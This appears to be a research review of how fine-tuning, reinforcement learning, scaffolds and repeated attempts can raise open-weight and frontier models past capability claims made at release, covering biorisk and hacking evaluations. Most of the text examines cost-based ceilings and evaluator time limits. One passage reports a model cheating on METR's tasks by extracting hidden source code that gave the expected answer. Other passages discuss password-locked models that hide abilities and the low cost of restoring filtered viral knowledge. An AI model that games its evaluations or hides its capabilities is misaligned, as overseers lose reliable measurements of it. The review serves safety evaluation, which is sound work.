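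Retrying might have achieved more. Wallace and colleagues fitted a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts failing in similar ways:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

When α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A smaller α makes each extra attempt worth less. Extrapolating from the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts on a private copy of the target's software.

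OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues also judged that gpt-oss would add little danger beyond that of the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the same level.

A marginal-risk argument depends on what rivals have released by the time of the decision. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing. Their scores strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss was no less capable than before. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach the High capability threshold without any of them looking like a major step, so they recommend that developers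 consider absolute risk too.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. They may also have underestimated the capabilities of gpt-oss itself, because they used simple scaffolds and a fairly small, incomplete set of training tasks, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try retraining the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some of the hacking results had wide margins of error.

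OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method while there was still time to change it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine, including better training data for the protocol tests. The review was limited to recommendations feasible within 14 working days, and it did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

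METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the protocol test, so a model that scores a little below o3 may be only slightly below the threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gap.

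### Restoring what developers left out

The clearest gains from fine-tuning are in specialised biological models, some of which are trained on DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that users could not easily apply the model to dangerous viruses. But many of the relevant sequences are public, so researchers have tested whether a user could add them back by fine-tuning.

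Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4. On the 110 training viruses, the median fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On the 12 unseen viruses, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, and a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73. The difference between 3.55 and 3.73 was not statistically significant, so the model had mostly learned the viruses in its training set.

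Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, even though it had never trained on that virus. It ranked an escape mutation above a harmless one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for an existing specialised tool. Some of what the model learned in training therefore transferred to a new virus, but anyone who wanted such predictions would have done better with the existing tool. The researchers had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read, which may have lowered its scores.

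Fine-tuning on some viruses can also improve a model's predictions for others, depending on how closely they are related. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on groups of related viruses, leaving out either one species or a whole genus, the next larger grouping. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip, the model predicted the omitted species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. For an omitted genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one experiment and not significantly in the other, even after much longer training.

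Wei and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means a perfect match. About 29 hours of training raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. But a simple statistical reading of the original model's activations already gave 0.159, so much of this information was present before fine-tuning. Training improved predictions of how deadly flu strains are by only about 5%. The researchers consider the resulting abilities modest and not readily exploitable.

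These experiments could not show how much of the lost ability had come back, because there was no version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, more so in larger models, but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins.

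Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched their unfiltered versions. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The computing cost rose roughly tenfold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and another three to six times from 650 million to 3 billion. The researchers think this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

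Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. A developer who removes one kind of data can therefore slow a user down, but fine-tuning on related data may restore some of the ability.

Filtering has worked better for general language models, but not well enough to stop a user who has the right data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Undoing the filtering took up to 305 million tokens of training, far more than it takes to reverse safety training added at the end. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this would still cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable set of texts.

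### What decides the size of the gain

Data is often the main constraint on fine-tuning. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 in 2026. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Fine-tuning on public virus sequences is cheap because other people have already paid for the data. Someone who wants to teach a model an unpublished laboratory technique may have to do the experiments first.

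More data of the same kind may also stop helping with the task that matters. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning of two small Qwen models kept raising their scores on biology questions like those in the training set after their scores on less familiar biology had peaked. An attacker who judged progress by practice questions could therefore end up with a model that was worse at the real task. Where good examples are scarce, open-weight models can also improve by learning from the outputs of stronger models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues closed about 40% of the gap between two models this way in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026).

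Fine-tuning takes less expertise than it did, because coding agents can do much of the work. In March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to repeat the Evo 2 experiment in a weekend for about $760. Black, who has the relevant expertise, had needed several weeks for the original. The agent found and prepared the data, ran the training and never refused. Median perplexity on the unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, although with so few viruses the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison with Black overstates the agent's ability, because it could use training code that other researchers had published after Black's work. The result also doesn't show that a novice could do the same, since Lukosiute is an AI engineer. Righetti and colleagues consider the danger from the resulting model low, because better public models already exist for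 some of the tasks that a malicious user would care about.

Computing power was not the main obstacle in any of these biological experiments. It could matter more for reinforcement learning on long tasks with a large language model, where every attempt costs money before the model can learn from it. But a large budget does not guarantee much improvement. OpenAI assumed a budget of at least a million dollars for gpt-oss and still found little improvement in hacking.

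The difference lies mostly in the starting model. Evo 2's developers had deliberately created a gap, which public data could partly fill. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had already done most of the useful training before release. METR's experiment with GPT-4 fits this pattern, because OpenAI's own training added far more than METR's work on the finished model. Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to overturn an inability claim when the model is generally strong but its developer has neglected the dangerous task or filtered out the relevant data.

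## Whether a model's weights limit what can be drawn out

Fine-tuning gave Evo 2 abilities that its developers had kept out of it, but barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Enhancements such as fine-tuning may only reveal abilities that training has already put in a model's weights, or they may add new ones. If they only reveal existing abilities, every model has a fixed limit at release, and a thorough enough test could find it. The post-release gain could then be no larger than the gap between the evaluators' best result and that limit. If enhancements can also add abilities, no test at release can find the limit.

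### Why the question needs a cost limit

A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so it also gives some probability to almost any text, including correct proofs, programs and plans. In this sense, nearly every model "contains" nearly every ability that can be put in writing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. This standard therefore doesn't distinguish a capable model from a random text generator.

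The useful difference between models is the cost of a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a user needs about 1/p attempts on average. That is about 100 attempts if p is 1%, and about a billion if p is one in a billion. At the roughly $10 that AISI paid for an average long hacking run, a billion attempts would cost about $10 billion. The weights may contain such an ability, but nobody can use it without guidance that raises p.

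Guiding a model can take little effort, though. Suppose a task has nine steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds one time in a billion. With the same weights, a user who can check each step before going on needs about ten tries per step, or 90 in all.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. They study a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the final layer and every question has one correct answer. When the training rewards only complete correct answers, the number of answers it has to check grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance that the base model (the model before this training) answers correctly. On questions where the base model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If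 the training can check every token as the model writes it, the number grows only in proportion to the length. The exponential figure is a worst case, so the proof does not predict how many answers would have to be checked to train a real model on a particular task.

A limit on cost is still not enough, because a prompt can supply the ability it is meant to reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore count a model as having a capability only if it shows the capability with some "reasonable" prompt. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. This definition suits the question of what a model knows, but an inability claim also has to cover attackers who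 can put the missing information in the prompt.

The more exact question is whether anyone can get the model to perform the task with a given budget and given outside help. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we cannot say whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or adds them until someone specifies the base model's state and how many attempts are feasible. Qu also notes that no finite number of failures can distinguish a success probability of zero from a very small one. This matters less for an inability claim than it seems, since an ability that nobody can feasibly draw out is no more dangerous than one that is absent. However, better guidance may later make drawing it out feasible.

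### Evidence for a ceiling

*LIMA* (2023) made an early argument that a model's weights limit what can be drawn out of it. The paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training. To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 prompts and responses, varying the prompts but keeping the responses in one style.

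Success with so few examples shows that a model's responses are easy to change, but it doesn't rule out further gains from more or different training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes this objection, noting that gains from a few thousand examples on tests of chat quality do not always carry over to harder abilities. The article still accepts a broader version of the idea, that later training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model.

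The hypothesis is also hard to test because it leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on three kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with a few examples, with changes to a few parameters, or with a good prompt. A model could be adaptable in one of these ways but not another.

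Yue and colleagues compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

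In one of the researchers' own training runs, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. Both can happen because training makes rewarded answers more likely at the expense of others. For example, a model might solve one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and pushes the second close to zero, the average score rises a lot, but the model now solves only one of the two problems.

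A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. Luck is even less plausible for the programming problems, where the code had to pass a set of tests.

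If this result holds generally, an evaluator can estimate what reinforcement learning would bring out of a model by giving the model many attempts before that training. Newer work mostly supports this for mathematics and physics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. It split each change in score into three parts: finishing within the token budget, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, about 82% of the change came from finishing within the budget, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they got more tokens.

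The third part, which would indicate a new ability, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five (3.5%) held up on resampling or reading. Eight failed tries are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, so a stricter test would probably have found fewer.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the improvement from reinforcement learning to individual tokens. On 120 problems from a hard mathematics competition, the training had raised the one-attempt score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers ran the original and trained models side by side and let the original write the answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This affected only about 4%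 of tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained one did, was alone enough to raise its score to 13.2%.

So the original model could do most of the reasoning once something else chose 4% of the tokens for it. But that is about 250 tokens in an average response in this experiment, and the researchers needed the trained model to identify them. When they used the original model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. An ability can depend on changing a small share of tokens and still be hard to draw out for someone who doesn't know the right choices.

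### Training that goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training or more interaction with an environment might change it. Some later experiments support that suggestion. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL project found reinforcement learning could expand what a model solves on tasks where the base model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Sun and colleagues thought this kind of evidence was hard to interpret because the training had mixed many kinds of problems. Yang's 20 models include the successor, ProRL v2, whose entire gain on physics at its training budget came from finishing on time. Longer training may therefore have added some ability on unfamiliar puzzles but little on physics.

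Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so that no model could have seen solutions in it, and chose a group of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned a reward of zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved slightly but still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then jumped, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

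This is strong evidence that 128 failures don't establish a limit on what the model can learn, but weaker evidence that its chance of success was zero at the start. Even 12,800 failures, or 128 on each of 100 test puzzles, would be compatible with an average chance of about one in 4,000. With the researchers' default settings, the 450 uneventful steps alone involved about 350,000 attempts. The partial credit also supplied guidance that the weights did not contain. The researchers found a practical way to produce an ability that had looked out of reach.

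Qu's experiments show that a small difference between models can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models could do either operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each. After identical reinforcement learning, two still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48% on average. Its logs showed that before training it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for the rewards to improve its performance.

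For the other two models, a hundred worked examples of combined operations were enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Qu's tasks are artificial and the models are tiny, but the result should worry an evaluator who has tested a dangerous task only as a whole, because a model that fails the whole task but passes every part of it may need very little help to complete it.

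Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Qu trained other versions that saw the second operation only inside combined problems. After 300 such examples, they almost always failed when given that operation by itself, yet after reinforcement learning they scored between 17% and 40% on the combined problems. An evaluator who had tested the operation by itself would have concluded that they lacked a necessary skill.

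Other researchers have found different ways to get training past an initial score of zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) mixed easier versions of a search problem into the training, and the model then solved hard versions that the base model could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) located the problems at the edge of a model's ability, added a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Scores rose both with one attempt per problem and with 256, the opposite of the narrowing Yue and colleagues found.

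Models can also learn combinations that their training never included. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed one pattern of operations, A/B + C, and everything built on it from the training data for an arithmetic puzzle. The base model could write formulas of this pattern but very rarely used them on the right puzzles. After reinforcement learning on other patterns, it learned to use this one too.

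The two sets of results are compatible. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. If the model sometimes succeeds, training mainly makes success more frequent. On tasks near the limit of its ability, training may produce something new, particularly if people supply partial credit, easier tasks or examples. The experiments that found a ceiling mostly gave the models no such help, but an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model can provide it.

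### Recovering abilities known to be there

When an evaluator fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement, the ability may be missing or the fine-tuning may have been poor. To separate these explanations, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered.

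On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

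Poor demonstrations worked much less well. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, became better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to bring out dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the newer model could do more than the older one, this training might not have revealed it.

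The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model then produced almost no correct solutions to reward. This is the 1/p problem again, although here the model certainly had the ability.

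An evaluator with expert demonstrations can therefore be fairly confident of recovering an ability that a model has but doesn't show. If no available expert can do the task well, there are no such demonstrations, and the evaluator has to hope that the model sometimes succeeds by itself. Tests for novel weapons may have this problem.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. The researchers had recently trained each model to perform well with the password, so the good behaviour was probably easy to bring back. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover. The method also cannot establish the upper limit of a model's ability. The researchers knew how much ability they had hidden and measured how much came back, which does not show whether more training would have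 taken the model further.

### The argument about an overhang

In AI safety, "overhang" means ability that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. Those who expect a large overhang argue that companies move on to the next model before getting the most out of the last one, so a model could be past a capability threshold long before any test shows it. Sceptics reply that many capable people try to improve these models and the results are often disappointing. They can point to METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold, which added a statistically insignificant 8 points.

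The best evidence for a large overhang comes from further training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that further training alone drove 18 months of progress. This claim comes from their firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI industry, and not from OpenAI. If it is true, anyone who judged that base model's potential by GPT-4o's performance would have badly underestimated it.

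On the InterCode hacking exercises, o1-preview with the old agent solved slightly more in one attempt than GPT-4o did in ten. If the two models share a base, the extra training helped slightly more than allowing ten attempts did, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. With the better agent, GPT-4o did much better than o1-preview had with the old one, so GPT-4o could also do most of what o1-preview did here without any retraining. The comparison is loose because o1-preview also writes more tokens before it acts.

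The progress from o1 to GPT-5 drew on new training material as well as ability already in the base model. Kourabi and Patel describe a large trade in this material. Developers hire doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks and model solutions, and they buy working copies of websites for agents to practise on. These copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. The material contains information about how to do the work, some of which the base model may never have had.

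OpenAI also made these improvements itself and released the results as new models, which needed their own assessments. Customers who could only send requests to GPT-4o could not have trained its base into o1. With an open-weight model, an outsider could attempt this, and the room for improvement depends on how much of this training the developer has already done. Kourabi and Patel estimate that the Qwen team, which publishes many open-weight models, was using only about 5% as much computation for later training as for the original training. According to Interconnects, the team behind the open model OLMoE raised its average score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the original training unchanged.

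METR's small gain is a reasonable guide to how much a new scaffold adds to a well-trained model. It is weak evidence of how much another million training tasks would add, which METR could not have tested.

The overhang has probably shrunk for coding and mathematics, where developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning. It may have shrunk less for work that is hard to grade automatically, such as planning a long laboratory project, because rewards are harder to produce. That difficulty would also hinder an outsider trying to exploit the remaining overhang.

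### Information from outside the weights

A ceiling makes most sense when the model works alone. Rewording or repeating a question gives the model hardly any new information, so the weights and the budget limit the result. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward adds a little, at most one bit of information per attempt and almost none if nearly every attempt fails. A worked solution supplies much more, which is why, in two of Qu's models, a hundred examples could achieve what reinforcement learning alone did not.

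For some tasks, tools can entirely remove the limit set by a model's weights. Suppose the flag in a hacking exercise consists of 20 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A model without tools has about one chance in 10²⁴ of guessing it on a given attempt, but a model with a command line can open the file that contains it. The flag is not in the weights, so studying them could not have revealed it, and guessing it would have taken too many attempts to be practical.

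Retrieval has a similar effect when one search depends on the result of another. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the director's name and then search for that person. If it may search only once per attempt, repeated attempts don't help unless it already knows the name. The researchers therefore measure success under limits on both the number of attempts and the rounds of tool use within each attempt.

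Zhai and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions of this kind, allowing up to five rounds and 64 attempts. The original model solved 77 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the original never solved, and missed one that the original did solve. On mathematics without tools, both versions solved 84. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when it has to gather information in sequence, but a net gain of four questions could easily be chance. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions is clearer. The fine-tuned version solved only 73, and the reinforcement-trained version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one never did, while missing one that it solved.

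New training data can raise the limit further, since it changes the weights. Yue and colleagues found this with distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. A limit measured on the original weights would therefore not have applied to the distilled model.

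The weights still affect how well a model uses the information it receives. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the agent searched ten paragraphs for each question, two of which contained the facts it needed. Even the best version failed 19 of the 100 questions in all 64 attempts. The researchers also found that training mainly improved how the agent used the paragraphs it retrieved, and improved its choice of searches less. Access to a dangerous fact therefore does not always make a model capable of the dangerous task, but an evaluator can find out whether it does only by giving the model the fact and testing it.

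## Attackers with more time and compute than evaluators

A model's weights limit what it can do, and how close anyone gets to that limit depends on how hard they search. Outside evaluators usually have a few days or weeks before release, while attackers can keep working for as long as they can use the model. But evaluators can get special versions of the model and help from its developer, and most would-be attackers are less skilled.

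### How the two sides compare

Calendar time is the easiest resource to document. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures on how long outside evaluators had with new models. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked its work. The table gives some of these figures, along with SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

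| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

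The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get much less. With three weeks or less, they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

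Developers' own tests can start much earlier. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release. But a model may change so much before release that early results no longer apply.

Governments are not always guaranteed access to models. The US order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI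 either.

Far more people use a model after release than before it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, while a popular model has many millions of users. Few of those users are looking for dangerous abilities, but a scaffold that someone publishes for ordinary programming may also help an attacker. Evaluators can use other people's work too. AISI has offered to license scaffolds from outsiders to test the full extent of models' capabilities.

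Developers have more computing power than almost any attacker, so their evaluations are limited by how much of it they assign to testing. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) lists the number of attempts allowed per hacking task in several published evaluations. Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and the British and American government institutes allowed 10 for o1. An attacker with a valuable target could pay for thousands of attempts.

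Whether the developer or the attacker has better specialist data depends on the attacker. Unlike a lone novice, a developer can hire experts to write training examples. But a state weapons programme may have unpublished laboratory results, and a criminal group may know a particular company's systems in detail.

Attackers also benefit from techniques discovered after the evaluation. For example, on a set of tests it published, Meta reported scores of 5% and 24% for two kinds of software flaw, and Google's Project Zero team later raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

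Finally, attackers may have a stronger motive than evaluators to keep going. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, earns over a billion dollars a year. An evaluator gets paid whether or not the last week of work finds anything, and a developer with a launch date has a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

### What evaluators have that attackers lack

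Evaluators often get a version of the model that does not refuse requests. An inability claim already assumes that attackers have such a version, but having it still gives evaluators an advantage over most customers of a closed model, who have to find a jailbreak first and may get worse answers when they use one.

Access to the model's internals, or permission to fine-tune it, would help more. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives each token can estimate its performance more directly than by running it repeatedly, which could reveal abilities too rare to show up in a few dozen attempts. But Charnock and colleagues found that companies often let outside evaluators do little more than send prompts and read the answers. If a company sells fine-tuning to its customers but does not offer it to evaluators, the customers have the advantage.

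Developers can also explain how to get good results from the model. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. Even so, METR (2026) could not measure the model's time horizon reliably, because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

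Evaluators normally work on a known task with a clear score, so they can quickly tell whether a new prompt or scaffold has helped. Someone planning a biological weapon would need laboratory work to get that feedback. But the evaluators' score measures performance on a stand-in for the dangerous task, and METR's experience shows that even a clear score can be hard to interpret.

### How much searching is enough

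Suppose some technique would push a model past its capability threshold, and each hour of work has a one in 5,000 chance of finding it. The chance of finding it within h hours is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^h.

Three evaluators working full time for about four weeks put in roughly 500 hours and have about a 10% chance of finding the technique. After release, 25 people working for a year put in about 50,000 hours, and their chance of missing it is about one in 20,000. An even chance of finding it takes about 3,500 hours.

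By the same formula, if better access made each of the evaluators' hours ten times as productive, 500 hours would find the technique 63% of the time. To match the 50,000 hours, each hour would have to be a hundred times as productive.

All this assumes that every hour is an independent try with the same chance of success. In practice, people tend to start with the same obvious ideas. If a thousand people each spend 50 hours trying the same things in the same order, they are no more likely to succeed than one person working for 50 hours, who has only a 1% chance. People can also do better than independent tries would, because they can share results and build on one another's work, and a new tool can make everyone more productive.

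The calculation also assumes that the technique exists. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, however long the search. A short failed search barely changes that estimate. After 500 hours without success, it falls only from 50% to about 47.5%.

Petrov and Volkov's experiment shows that development time can be a poor predictor of results. In March 2025 they invited AI teams to a hacking competition with 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17 hours, yet both solved 19 challenges. The second team had adapted two existing agents, so it was building on much more work by other people.

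The contest was also too easy to separate the best agents. Another agent that solved 19 was an ordinary copy of Claude Code that the organisers had prompted for such challenges. In a larger competition later that month, the Claude Code agent solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the agent that had taken 500 hours to build solved 20. About two thirds of the new challenges required interacting with external machines, which the Claude Code agent was not designed to do. Some of the 500 hours may therefore have gone into abilities that the first contest did not test.

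### What $36 of computing added

Wei and colleagues measured what an attacker could achieve with an open-weight model, a small budget and no outside help, such as hints from experts or stronger models. Excluding such help makes it easier to tell how much of the danger comes from the model itself, which matters if a court has to decide whether the model's developer is liable.

The researchers considered five changes that such an attacker could make. Three use computing power during the attack:

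- making repeated attempts at the same task
- allowing more rounds of commands and responses within each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure

The other two use it beforehand, on practice tasks:

- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows

Preparation can improve performance on many later targets, while computing power spent during an attack helps only with that target.

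The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, and tasks from InterCode, the high-school hacking exercises on which GPT-4o improved so much in 2024. After removing 10 faulty exercises, they used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test. With one attempt and up to 20 rounds, the unmodified agent had an average success rate of 0.58.

The researchers then allowed eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, which would cost less than $36 to rent. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 0.81. That is an increase from about 21 of the 36 exercises to at least 29.

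The best method was to have the model revise its instructions after each failure. The budget allowed at most 15 revisions or 33 plain repetitions, but revising worked better because each new attempt could avoid earlier mistakes. An evaluation that reports only the success rate over repeated identical attempts can therefore understate what an attacker could do. Extra rounds helped less, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating one command.

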